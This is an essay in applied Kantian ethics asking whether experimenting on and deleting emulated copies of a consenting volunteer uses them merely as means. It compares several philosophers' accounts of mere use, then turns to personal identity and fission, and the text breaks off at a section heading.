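# Using Deletable Copies of a Person as Research Subjects: The Mere-Means Objection

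## Copies of a person as research subjects, and the objection stated

Whole brain emulation is a proposal to scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a computer model built from the scan. If the model were faithful enough, it would think and act as that brain would. An emulation is a program, so whoever holds it could copy, alter and erase it, and several writers have described experiments that would do all of these things to emulated people. Such experiments would face an objection from Immanuel Kant's ethics, which forbids using persons merely as means.

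In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the classic description of the technique, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reserve the term "person emulation" for a model that reproduces one particular mind. The person whose brain researchers scan is the original, and each running emulation they start from the scan is a copy.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches outputs, from an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write in the diarist's voice and repeat the diarist's opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

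Sandberg and Bostrom also suppose that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how memories or intentions arise in it. The researchers would need a record of the brain's parts and wiring, and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This is awkward for research on copies, because a team that can run a mind without knowing how it works cannot calculate what an edit will do to it, and has to make the edit and observe the result.

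### What software allows

Copying an emulation would be quick, and Sotala (2012) notes in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that the only cost would be the hardware to run the copy. Two copies from the same scan would share all their memories from before the scan but form separate ones afterward. They would diverge even in identical surroundings, because brains are noisy and perhaps chaotic systems. Sandberg and Bostrom still expect each copy to stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

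A copy's speed depends on its hardware. On a fast enough machine, a copy could live through ten days while one day passes in the laboratory, so it helps to count its life in subjective days, the days as the copy lives them.

Researchers could also edit a copy. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines software changes that mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic alterations. A variant is a copy whose memory, mood, abilities or values researchers have changed.

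A copy can be archived, deleted or rolled back. Archiving stops the copy but keeps its state so that someone could run it again, while deletion erases the state too. Rollback returns a copy to an earlier saved state and erases whatever it has lived through since. On the machine, rolling a copy back to Monday looks much like deleting it and starting Monday's saved state afresh. Shulman describes employers doing this with tired workers, deleting the tired emulation and starting a rested one from storage. In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy that runs on emulations, most of the population consists of temporary copies that are each deleted after one short task. *Can software suffer?* (2014) reports that Anders Sandberg, in an article on the ethics of emulation, asked what happens if we "kill" one version of a person and leave others running.

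### The state of the technology in 2026

No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. The best-known recent demonstration came in March 2026, when Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, showed a model of 139,255 fruit fly neurons driving a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. The model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its own connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which human checkers had fully corrected 104 of some 16,000 cells. They found no organism in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons individually and at the same time. Stanford University announced plans for a "digital twin" of the human brain in November 2026, with five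 years of data collection ahead and, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes, open questions about its feasibility and use. The Slovenian magazine Monitor, in *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov* (2026), describes a model that would learn from recordings of brain activity much as a language model learns from text, which sounds like a simulation rather than an emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away, but Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) allows that detailed human emulations may never be feasible.

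### Why anyone would want to experiment on copies

Some of the reasons are ordinary scientific and medical reasons. A faithful model would let neuroscientists watch perception or decision-making under controlled conditions, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that clinicians see it as a faster and cheaper way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments. None of this strictly requires a whole person, since a model of one brain region might be enough for many purposes.

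Mental enhancement is different, because what the researchers want to know is how the whole person turns out. Suppose that some change to the brain promises better memory or sounder judgement. Somebody has to have it first, and the damage to a living brain may be permanent. Shulman describes how software would get round this. A team could put thousands or millions of copies of one emulation through different teaching methods, or make different changes to their software, test how they perform, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. He expects most of the software changes to leave copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, with improvement in a few cases, and he regards the ability to delete the failures as essential to the whole search. (Shulman was working out what economic competition would favour. He was not recommending it.)

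Changes to a person's values are a particular worry. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* considers enhanced emulations as one route to people capable of managing advanced AI. It lists the advantages of having a brain in a computer: researchers could fork it, repeat a run exactly and compare two versions that differ by a single change. It also rates the danger of ending up with a human-like mind with distorted values as much higher for emulation than for the other methods it covers. A person whose values have shifted may feel well and report no fault. Comparing their choices with those of an unedited copy in the same situations would reveal the shift, and it is hard to think of another kind of subject that would be as exact a control.

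Sotala adds that some changes would do harm only in the long run, so each copy might have to undergo intensive tests over an extended period. This makes the ethics harder, because a careful team has a reason to keep its copies running longer, and a copy that has run longer has more of a life to lose when the tests end.

### Ana and her 200 copies

Ana, a healthy adult, learns what a research team is planning and agrees to have her brain scanned. The team starts 200 copies from the scan. Fifty run unedited as a comparison group. The other 150 each have some change to memory, mood, abilities or values, so that the team can learn which changes help and which do damage. The copies run for ten subjective days on average, ranging from six hours to three weeks, and the team deletes each copy at the end of its run. Together the copies live through about 2,000 days, or roughly five and a half years.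 Ana goes home after the scan and lives on. Other people, most of whom she will never meet, get safer enhancements as a result.

An unedited copy wakes with everything Ana remembered up to the scan, including her conversation with the team, her decision to say yes, and her plans for the following weekend.

The example stipulates two things that present science does not support. The first is that Ana survives the scan. To map a brain at the level of synapses, researchers now have to take it from a dead body, fix it with chemicals and cut it into very thin sections. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the technology's prospects, identifies what look like basic physical barriers to scanning a living brain in the same detail. Ana survives in the example because a living original gives the defenders of the research their best case. The second stipulation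 is that the copies can learn. Most emulation work so far leaves the connections between neurons frozen, and the memo estimates that a human emulation of that sort might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Ana's copies have to remember in the afternoon what happened in the morning, because otherwise there would be little in them to test and they could not follow an explanation of what was happening.

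Shulman's reason for deleting the copies instead of archiving them is that deletion frees computing power for the next experiment, but archiving would free the processors just as well. Computing power would be scarce. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 high-end AI chips for each emulation running at human speed, so 200 copies running together would occupy about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity projected in the memo for the end of 2026. The only additional saving from deletion is storage. The memo puts the state of one emulation at three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), so the archive for all 200 could approach a million terabytes before any compression. Storing that much data would be expensive, but the expense is a much weaker reason for erasing the copies than the need for processors is for stopping them.

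Bradley and Saad discuss a similar case, an emulation called Emma, whom a company assembles from scans of thousands of volunteers. She becomes coherent only after the equivalent of millions of years of trial and error. She is not a copy of any one person, so nobody could claim to have consented for her as one might consent for oneself. Each of Ana's copies, by contrast, begins from one adult who knew the plan and accepted it. If shared origin can ever excuse what researchers do to an emulation, it should do so in Ana's case.

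### Kant's formula and the mere-means objection

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant states the rule that philosophers call the Formula of Humanity: "So act that you use the humanity, whether in your own person or in ..." Kleingeld gives this translation in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020).

Kleingeld explains "humanity" as what Kant thought distinguishes human beings from other animals, namely the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination. The word does not refer here to the human species or to kindness. Someone exercises this capacity by keeping a promise that has become inconvenient, because promises bind, or by taking up a project because it seems worth doing, whatever they feel like that day. The description does not mention cells or a body. If Ana can weigh reasons and adopt aims, and a copy reproduces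 the brain processes by which she does so, then the copy could have the same capacity. A severe enough edit might destroy it, but in the example all 150 variants can still set ends and act on principles, however altered their moods or abilities.

The formula allows people to use one another as means, but not merely as means. In an example of Kant's that Kleingeld repeats, you use a mason to build your house while the mason uses you to earn money, and neither of you does wrong. People have long applied the rule outside philosophy, in struggles against slavery and in the ethical codes that govern medical research. Almost everyone agrees that it forbids secretly using people in dangerous medical experiments. Ana's copies are also research subjects, and many of them undergo changes that are likely to harm them, so the comparison with those experiments is not far-fetched.

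The mere-means objection to the research can be set out in four premises:

1. The copies are persons.
2. The research uses the copies as means to other people's ends.
3. It uses them merely as means.
4. Using a person merely as a means is wrong.

If all four are true, the research is wrong, however useful its results.

The objection assumes that the copies are persons, which is contested. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026), an issue of the Digital Minds Newsletter, summarises the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness belongs to living biological systems and not to computation. If Seth is right, there may be nobody for the team to wrong. We can still grant the assumption, because the question is what researchers would owe to emulated persons if there were any. The research clearly uses the copies, since the team starts them in order to get results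 from them. Kant held that using persons merely as means is wrong without exception. Someone who believes that large enough benefits can justify anything will reject that principle and won't need either reply below.

For everyone else the argument depends on whether the team uses the copies *merely* as means, and philosophers disagree about what makes use "mere" use. Defenders of the research can point out that every copy comes from Ana, who agreed, and that a copy that remembers agreeing is not much like a prisoner whom doctors experiment on in secret. They can also point out that no copy runs for more than three weeks, and that Ana, with all the memories the copies started from, is still alive when the last of them is gone. Shulman mentions a view on which deleting an emulation and replacing it with a copy from the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of a night out. But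 Ana's team does not replace the copies it deletes, and Kant's formula has no exception for persons who exist only for a short time, so anyone who appeals to the copies' short lives has to explain why that matters to the charge of mere use.

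## What makes the use of a person "merely" use

Philosophers who work with Kant's rule have defined "merely" in several incompatible ways. Their definitions give different results for everyday cases such as tennis matches and surprise parties, and also for Ana's copies. The differences are easiest to see when all the definitions are applied to the same case.

The team starts one of the fifty unedited copies, tests it for ten subjective days and deletes it. Nobody asks the copy whether it will take part, and nothing it says or feels would change the schedule. This is the fixed run. The stoppable run is the same, except that the team would stop if the copy began to suffer badly. It would still carry on over the copy's objections. If the copy feels well throughout, the two runs look the same from outside and differ only in what the team was prepared to do. Ana agreed to the experiment before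 the scan, but whether her agreement could count as the copy's is a separate question, and for now it counts only as hers.

### Using someone and benefiting from them

*Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a runner who enjoys a stranger's singing as she passes, and so benefits from the stranger without using him. On the definition Kerstein favours, you use another person if you intentionally do something to or with them to achieve an end of yours, and you intend their presence or participation to help. A passenger uses a bus driver to get across town. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing does not use the spectator, who is only in the way.

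By this definition, the team uses the copy in both runs because it starts the copy to get results from it. The people who later receive safer enhancements are more like the runner. Deletion is harder to classify. When the team erases the copy after the tests to free storage, the copy's presence no longer contributes to anything, and the team treats it much as the usher treats the spectator. The mere-means objection therefore applies to deletion mainly because erasure is one of the conditions under which the team uses the copy. Anyone who thinks erasure is wrong in itself needs a further argument, such as one about killing.

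On Kleingeld's definition, you use another person as a means if, in the reasoning behind your action, that person serves to promote your ends. She imagines a woman at a dark, muddy music festival who mistakes a man in a drunken coma for a large bag and sits on him. An onlooker might say that the woman is using the man as a seat, but in her own reasoning she is using a bag.

A research team that honestly took its copies for unconscious software would be in her position. This is a problem for anyone who hopes Kant's rule would protect emulations from people who doubt that they are persons. The excuse has limits, though. Kleingeld (2024) writes in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, a reply to her critics, that a false belief may not clear an agent who is to blame for holding it. She is discussing false beliefs that someone has consented, but a careless belief about who counts as a person should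 probably excuse no more. Ana's team does not have this excuse, because it knows what it is running.

### The false promise

Most of the definitions come from one short passage in the *Groundwork*. Someone who needs money borrows it and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Kant thinks the borrower will see at once that this uses the lender merely as a means. He explains that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him", and so cannot "himself contain the end of this action". He adds that this is even clearer in attacks on people's freedom and property.

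*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* separates two conditions in Kant's passage about the borrower who lies to a lender, one about consent and one about containing the end. To contain an end presumably means to have it as an aim of one's own. The lender has agreed to a loan, but has neither agreed to nor adopted the borrower's real aim, which is to get the money and keep it. Kant does not explain how the two conditions fit together, or what he means by saying that the lender "cannot possibly" agree. He may mean that the lie itself prevents the lender from agreeing, or that agreeing would be irrational, or he may only be explaining why the lender has not in fact agreed.

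### Whether the person could share the aim

Christine Korsgaard takes "cannot" to be about choice. Another person cannot share your end if the way you act prevents them from choosing whether to contribute to it. This fits the false promise well, since the lie hides the borrower's aim and the lender never gets to decide whether to contribute to it. Force also prevents this choice, even when nothing is hidden. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* quotes Korsgaard's claim that coercion and deception "by their nature give their victims no opportunity to consent". In the fixed run, the copy may know what the experiment is for, because it remembers the team explaining it, but it has no choice about contributing. It has no more choice in the stoppable run, so on this reading the team uses it merely as a means in both.

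Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's test misses some of the worst cases, because an action fails it only if the action is by its nature impossible to agree to. Lying fails, since a lie doesn't work on anyone who knows about it, but killing a healthy person to transplant their organs passes, because a radical altruist could agree to it. Applied this way, the test would also let the fixed run pass, since somebody could agree to a ten-day experiment that ends in deletion, and Ana did. But Korsgaard's remark about force suggests that she would look instead at what this team does to this copy, and then the run fails.

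Some innocent people also seem to fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some young men lost on a mountain in the Rockies, late in the day and without water, who spot a hiker they had seen parking below and follow him down. They keep out of sight because they are embarrassed. The hiker has no chance to choose whether to help them, yet few people would accuse them of using him merely as a means. Papadaki (2016), in *Treating Others Merely as Means*, a reply to an article of Kerstein's with the same title, would add that the other person must have a right to make the choice. The young men then pass the test if the hiker has no right to decide who walks behind him, but we need a theory of rights before we can apply it. This hardly matters for the copy, since a person's claim to decide how to spend the rest of their life is about as strong as such claims get.

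Another reading of "cannot share" relies on Kant's principle that a rational person who wills an end must also will the necessary means within their power, or else give up the end. So it is irrational to pursue two ends at once while knowing that success in one rules out the means to the other. On this reading, a person cannot share your end if it would thwart an end of theirs in this way and they would refuse to give theirs up even knowing everything that your success would bring about. The relevant end is your proximate end, the one you aim to achieve directly by using the person. A doctor who plans to kill a healthy patient for his heart and lungs may ultimately aim to save lives, and the patient may share that aim. But if the patient also wants to go to his daughter's wedding and would not give that up, he cannot share the doctor's proximate end of getting the organs.

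Fair competition is an awkward case for the idea that we merely use people when we use them for ends they cannot share. Suppose two tennis players each want to finish the year as the top player. Neither can share the other's end without willing their own defeat, and neither would give up their own. If this were enough for mere use, each would wrong the other by playing to win, even if both kept to the rules.

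On this reading, whether the team uses the copy merely as a means depends on the copy's other aims. It wakes with Ana's plans for the weekend, and presumably with hopes for the next thirty years, and ten days of tests followed by deletion would defeat nearly all of them. If it would hold on to those plans, it cannot share the team's end, and the team uses it merely as a means. But the copy comes from a volunteer, and it might be willing to give up its plans for the research. In that case it can share the end, and the charge fails on this ground even though nobody asked the copy. It is strange that the copy's generosity should clear the team when the team never tried to find out about it. The same reasoning applies to the stoppable run, because the team's readiness to stop if the copy is in pain does nothing for the copy's plans.

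### Whether the person could refuse

Onora O'Neill's account relies on the other idea in the passage, consent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, an agent uses another person merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use, and a person can consent only if they could also prevent the use by refusing. A technician who lies to a customer about what is wrong with her refrigerator leaves her no real chance to refuse, because she does not know what she would be refusing. A mugger also leaves his victim no chance, since he will take the money whatever the victim says. The team is like the mugger in both runs, because the copy cannot prevent its use by refusing. Even in the stoppable run, the copy could end the experiment by suffering badly but not by saying no.

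In the best-known counterexample, someone finds a jogger unconscious and not breathing in a park and gives her cardiopulmonary resuscitation. She cannot refuse, but nobody thinks her rescuer has wronged her. We could limit the account to cases where the agent has made the other person unable to refuse, but then it would fail to cover a man who assaults someone whom a stranger has drugged. It would also still imply that you wrong your sister-in-law by lying to her about your Saturday plans to keep your spouse's birthday party a surprise.

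In O'Neill's own wording, to use someone as a mere means is to act on a maxim, or general principle of action, that they could not also adopt. Kleingeld replies that this covers too much. If my maxim is never to help anyone and I watch you drown, you cannot agree to my maxim and I have behaved terribly, but I have not *used* you for anything.

In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), Kerstein answers these difficulties by requiring both failures at once. An agent uses another merely as a means if it is reasonable for the agent to believe that the other can neither consent to the use nor share the end. This hybrid account handles the troublesome cases well. A tennis player can stay out of the tournament, so consent is possible even though the end cannot be shared. The sister-in-law cannot refuse, but she can share the aim of keeping your spouse from suspecting anything. The jogger can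 presumably share the aim of staying alive. Kerstein also makes an exception that covers self-defence. If a victim shoves one mugger into another to get away, the first mugger can neither refuse nor share the victim's end, but he is prevented from sharing it by his own use of someone merely as a means.

The copy cannot refuse, so on the hybrid account its case again depends on whether it could share the team's end. If it would not give up its plans, and the team has good reason to think so, the team uses it merely as a means. If it would give them up, the account leaves the matter open, because Kerstein offers only a sufficient condition for mere use. Papadaki objects that neither of the accounts Kerstein combines explains how someone can use a servile person merely as a means, a possibility Kantians want to keep. A copy that was too ready to put others first could raise the same problem.

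### What it would be rational to accept

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), discusses two quite different ideas, and each leaves the defenders of the research a way out.

On one account, you do not use a person merely as a means if you try to use them only in ways to which they could *rationally* consent, and you succeed. A person could rationally consent if, given the choice, they would have sufficient reasons to agree. Parfit thinks that we have partial reasons to look after ourselves and those close to us, and impartial reasons to make things go better for anyone, and that we may often rationally act on either. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on a trapdoor above a railway. A bystander can open the trapdoor by remote control, so that the pedestrian falls in front of a train and his death stops it from killing five others. The pedestrian has ample reason to refuse. On Parfit's view,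 he may also have sufficient reason to accept, because five people would live. If he does, the bystander who opens the trapdoor need not be using him merely as a means.

Many people regard this as a refutation. The same reasoning would clear a surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs to save five others while the patient, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "is begging for his life". Kleingeld adds that Kant gives the idea no support, since he condemns theft without first asking whether the owner had good reason to part with the goods.

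If the idea did work, it could show that neither run merely uses the copy, provided that safer enhancements gave the copy sufficient reason to take part and the team used it only in ways it had sufficient reason to accept. But the copy is one of fifty control subjects, and the results would be nearly as good with forty-nine. Whether it has sufficient reason to give up everything after the tenth day may depend on whether it should count only its own small contribution or what all fifty achieve together.

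On Parfit's other idea, we use someone merely as a means if we use them and also regard them as a mere tool, a person "whose well-being and moral claims we ignore". We would do anything to such a person if it served our purposes. A clear example is a kidnapper who would do anything to a hostage to get the ransom. The team in the fixed run fits this description, since nothing about the copy would change its plans, but the team in the stoppable run does not, because it would give up its results rather than let the copy suffer badly.

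But if this is what mere use means, mere use is not always wrong. Parfit imagines a gangster who regards the person serving his coffee as a tool and would do anything to her that served his interests. Today it suits him to pay, so he does. His attitude is rotten, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. The objection's fourth premise, that using a person merely as a means is wrong, is then false as it stands. Critics of the fixed run would have to find the wrong in what the team does to the copy.

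On the literal reading, some people whom Kant condemned would also not count as using others merely as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a false promiser who would never murder the lender's family and would not lie if the lie might bankrupt the lender. He does not regard the lender as a mere tool, but for Kant he still uses the lender merely as a means. The team in the stoppable run resembles him because it limits what it will do but does as it likes within that limit. Parfit also considers a stronger principle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means*, on which it is wrong even to come close to treating someone merely as a means, for example by giving too little weight to their well-being. A team that would ignore everything short of severe suffering may well come close to doing so.

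### Consent as a limit on the user

Kleingeld thinks that most of her predecessors looked in the wrong place. They ask what the person on the receiving end does, can or could agree to. She asks what part that person's agreement plays in the reasoning of the person who uses them. On her definition, your use of someone is mere use if and only if

1. that person serves as a means to an end of yours,
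2. and you have not made the use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their consent,
3. where consent means their genuine actual consent to serving your end in that particular way.

Consent is not genuine if it rests on deception, manipulation or misunderstanding, and consent that people would or ought to give is not actual consent. Kleingeld finds support in Kant's remarks about servants, from lectures he gave while writing the *Groundwork*. Kant says that a person who contracts with a servant must treat the servant as an end as well as a means, and so the servant "must also will it."

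Kleingeld's second condition matters most, and she explains it with the example of a genocidal dictator who picks victims for dangerous medical experiments. One victim is a committed utilitarian who sincerely consents because he thinks the benefits to humanity outweigh his own agony. The dictator laughs at this, because she would have used him anyway. It would be odd to say that she uses every victim except him merely as a means, when she treats them all alike and for the same reason. On Kleingeld's account, the dictator uses all of them merely as means. That would still be true if she decided to take only victims who consent because she found it funny, since she would be requiring consent on a whim and not because she felt bound to.

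In the fixed run, the team uses the copy merely as a means because it never asks for the copy's consent, and so does not make the use depend on it. This is true even if the copy would gladly have agreed, just as the utilitarian's consent does not affect the dictator's guilt. The team also uses the copy merely as a means in the stoppable run, even though it is ready to stop for severe suffering. Kleingeld mentions a slave owner who lets his slaves rest during the hottest part of the day. The slaves want the rest, but the owner decides whether they get it, and he still uses them merely as means. Similarly, the team decides how much suffering is enough to stop the run.

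The team might say that it did get consent, from Ana. Kleingeld discusses a careful researcher, Immanuela, who uses only people who have consented. She later discovers that one subject's identical twin had signed in the subject's place. Immanuela has not used the subject merely as a means, because she did everything she should have done and someone deceived her. Ana's team does not have this defense, because it knows that Ana signed the form. It needs an argument for treating her signature as the copy's.

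### Wrong despite consent

All of the consent accounts assume that consent is always relevant. Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, argues that Kant's example of borrowing money has misled people. We may lend money or not as we please, so consent settles whether the borrower has done wrong, but consent can't release us from every duty. She calls a duty consent-sensitive if the person you owe it to can release you from it by consenting, and consent-insensitive if they cannot. On her definition, X uses Y merely as a means exactly when X uses Y and, in doing so, violates a duty of either kind that X owes to Y.

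Her main example of a consent-insensitive duty is the duty not to kill. She borrows the legal theorist Victor Tadros's proposal that if it would be wrong for you to do something to yourself for the sake of a goal, your consent does not make it right for someone else to do it to you for that goal. Kant held that people have a dignity that rests on their capacity for morality, and that they may not destroy that capacity in themselves for ends they merely happen to have. Together, these claims imply that a person who kills you for such an end uses you merely as a means, even if you agreed. Fahmy similarly argues that nobody can release others from the duty to treat them with respect. She does not think the duty against killing holds in every case. Kant left open whether a man with rabies did wrong when he killed himself before the disease could make him a danger to others, and Fahmy sees room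 for some assisted dying when a patient is about to lose their mind.

Both runs fail Fahmy's test even without so controversial a claim. We have a duty not to interfere with other people's bodies or persons unless they agree, which is why surgery without consent is battery. The team breaks this consent-sensitive duty by starting the copy, testing it and keeping it from doing anything else for ten days, all without its agreement. Fahmy's account differs from the others in that it could condemn the experiment even if the copy fully agreed, provided that deletion kills the copy and the research counts as an end the team is free to pursue or not.

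Fahmy accepts that, on her definition, we have to know our duties before we can tell who uses whom merely as a means. Many Kantians had hoped to do the reverse and derive duties from the prohibition on mere use. On her view, the prohibition depends on the other half of Kant's formula, the command to treat humanity always as an end, and we must derive the duties from that command. But nobody has yet worked out what people owe to emulations, so we can't apply her definition in the cases where we most want guidance until we answer that question.

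### The verdicts compared

The table gives each account's verdict on the two runs, leaving Ana's own agreement aside.

| Account | What decides the matter | Fixed run | Stoppable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| End sharing, Korsgaard's reading | Whether the team's conduct prevents the copy from choosing to contribute | Merely as a means | Merely as a means |
| End sharing, practical irrationality | Whether the copy would give up the plans that the run defeats | Merely as a means if it would not | Same |
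| Possible consent (O'Neill) | Whether the copy could prevent the run by refusing | Merely as a means | Merely as a means |
| Hybrid (Kerstein) | Whether the team can reasonably believe that the copy can neither consent nor share the end | Merely as a means if the copy would not give up its plans; otherwise open | Same |
| Possible rational consent (Parfit) | Whether the copy has sufficient reason to agree and the team keeps to such uses | Not merely as a means if so | Same |
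| Mere tool (Parfit) | Whether the team ignores the copy's well-being and moral claims | Merely as a means, though this alone does not make it wrong | Not merely as a means, but perhaps close |
| Agent-focused actual consent (Kleingeld) | Whether the team makes the run conditional on the copy's consent, on principle | Merely as a means | Merely as a means |
| Duty-based (Fahmy) | Whether the use breaks a duty the team owes to the copy | Merely as a means | Merely as a means |

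Only the mere-tool reading separates the two runs, because it is the only one on which concern for the copy's well-being counts by itself. The other readings depend on whether the copy has a say, or could accept the use, and a team can care a great deal about the copy's comfort without giving the copy any say. Laboratories defending themselves would most naturally adopt rules about distress, but on most of these accounts such rules do not address the mere-means objection.

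The conditional verdicts have a different cause. The practical-irrationality reading, the hybrid account and rational consent all depend on what the copy would give up or has reason to accept. Two teams could therefore do the same thing to two copies, without asking either, and one team could be innocent because its copy happened to be unusually self-sacrificing. For Kleingeld this is the same problem as in the dictator's case, and it is the best reason to prefer her approach in research. She points out that people generally understand informed consent as researchers' obligation to make participation depend on an answer they have taken care to get. A scientist who experiments on people in secret has not met that obligation, even if the subjects later say that they would have agreed.

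### Objections to the actual-consent account

Kleingeld's account has drawn more published criticism than most others. The most common objection is that it condemns rescuers. Kleingeld originally answered that someone who rescues the collapsed jogger from a wish to help is not using the jogger at all. Fahmy finds this unconvincing, since the rescuer works on the jogger's body to achieve an end, and Kleingeld herself holds that using a person's body counts as using the person. Kerstein gives a harder case, in which an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency room with severe injuries that only an experimental technique could treat, and the doctor enrols the patient in a study of it. The doctor is certainly using the patient, who has not consented.

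In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld adds a presumption of consent. We may assume that people who collapse want to live, unless we learn otherwise, because every other assumption is morally worse. Consent to the treatment is not consent to the study, so the researchers should ask about the study as soon as they can and exclude the patient's data if the answer is no. This seems reasonable, though it weakens the claim that only *actual* consent will do. The presumption doesn't help Ana's team, who have no need to presume anything because the copy is awake and can talk.

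Claudia Blöser objects that people can consent to others using them merely as means, so consent cannot be what makes use permissible. In her example, a dictator experiments only on people who consent, apparently because there are enough willing utilitarians to make this convenient. Kleingeld replies that Blöser has left the words "as a matter of moral principle" out of the definition, and that a dictator who takes volunteers to save trouble does not regard their consent as a moral limit. To Blöser's example of sweatshops, she answers that consent under such pressure is not genuine. Her answer about the dictator is fair. But suppose a conscientious researcher, who would never touch anyone who had not agreed, proposes to kill a willing volunteer for the data. Kleingeld can say that it is wrong to ask people for consent they ought not to give, and wrong to go ahead if they give it, but she cannot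 easily say that this researcher uses the volunteer *merely as a means*. Fahmy thinks this shows a fault in the definition, because killing someone for data is about as clear an example of wrongful use as there could be. The dispute is partly about labels, but it matters for the mere-means objection because a team that sincerely asked every copy and accepted refusals would escape that objection on Kleingeld's account and might not on Fahmy's.

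*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that no consent account can be what Kant meant. Kant thought that two unmarried people who have sex use each other merely as means, however willing they are, and that people can use even themselves merely as means. To readers who think Kant was wrong about sex and prefer the consent account, the paper replies that servile people exist and agree to all sorts of things that nobody should do to them. The argument from Kant's texts has some force against Kleingeld's claim to interpret Kant, since the passages on marriage are hard to reconcile with her definition. It does much less to defend the fixed run, where the copy has agreed to nothing.

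Some uses seem too trivial to need consent. If you look out of the window to see whether pedestrians are wearing coats, and dress accordingly, you have used them to find out about the weather without asking. Fahmy concludes that on Kleingeld's account you have used them merely as means. Standing in another person's shadow to keep the sun out of your eyes raises the same difficulty. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld answers Fahmy on the jogger and on theft (she argues that a thief who uses my property thereby uses me), but she does not discuss the pedestrians. Perhaps her account needs some limit on which uses require consent, such as Fahmy's idea that the use must break a duty. Whatever the limit is, a ten-day experiment on a person would require consent.

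Irina Schumski and Oliver Sensen ask whether an account based on the agent's reasoning can tell us which *actions* are wrong. Kleingeld had described a would-be hero who searches parks for unconscious joggers because he wants to be famous. He uses the jogger merely as a means to his own glory, yet he ought to resuscitate her. Kleingeld answers that we have to judge the action and the reasoning separately. Resuscitating the jogger is a duty, and others could do it for good reasons, so the action is permissible although his reasoning is not. She contrasts this with actions that nobody can perform without using another person merely as a means, such as taking an unsuspecting person's organs. Running a copy regardless of whether it consents is also such an action, since better motives would not help. Running the same tests on a copy that had freely agreed would be a different action.

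### Whether the rule has exceptions

Kant wrote "never merely as a means", and Kleingeld takes "never" literally. She holds that using someone against their objections is never justified, even for an end that morality requires us to pursue, and that we have to pursue that end some other way. Kerstein's *How to Treat Persons* (2013) instead treats mere use as wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a strong moral reason against it, which other reasons can sometimes outweigh. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this abandons much of what made Kant's theory worth having, including the hope of explaining all of morality from principles without exceptions. Others will think that a rule no consequence could override is the part of Kant's theory most in need of repair. If Kleingeld is right and Ana's team uses its copies merely as means, no benefit to anyone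 else can justify the research. If Kerstein is right, the fourth premise of the mere-means objection gives only a strong reason against the research, and the team may still argue that its results are important enough to outweigh that reason.

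## Whether the copy is the original or someone else

Kant's formula covers using oneself as well as other people. But philosophers have designed their accounts of mere use almost entirely for cases in which one person uses another. If Ana and her copies are one person, those accounts may not apply to her agreeing to the research.

Copy 17 is an unedited copy whose run lasts three weeks, the longest in the experiment. It wakes believing that it is Ana, and the woman who goes home also believes that she is Ana. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes two meanings of "the same". Two white billiard balls are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it no longer looks as it did, but it is numerically identical to the ball it was before, because it is one and the same ball. When copy 17 starts, its mind is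 exactly like Ana's. The question is whether it is also numerically identical to her, that is, whether it is the same person.

### Copying as fission

Fission occurs when one person has two or more successors, each continuous with that person in memory and character. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, from the same book, Parfit imagines that he is one of three identical triplets. An accident destroys his body and his brothers' brains, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into each brother. Each patient wakes up remembering Parfit's life and believing that he is Parfit. People have survived with only one working hemisphere, so if only one transplant had worked, we would say that Parfit had survived. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" But he cannot be both patients, since they are two people who could live on opposite sides of the world, and nothing makes him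 one of them rather than the other.

Ana's scan is also a case of fission, with 201 successors (the woman who goes home and the 200 copies). Unlike Parfit's two patients, these successors are not equally related to the original, because only the woman who goes home has Ana's brain. Parfit's Branch-Line Case is closer. A man often travels to Mars by a machine that destroys his body on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. One day he tries a new model that doesn't destroy his body, but he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, while his replica has forty years ahead of him. Over a video link, the replica promises to care for the man's wife and children and to finish his book, which consoles the man only a little.

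Copy 17 is in the dying man's position. It has three weeks left, and someone else with the same memories will carry on the life it remembers. The dying man at least has the original body, which copy 17 lacks.

### Parfit: what matters without identity

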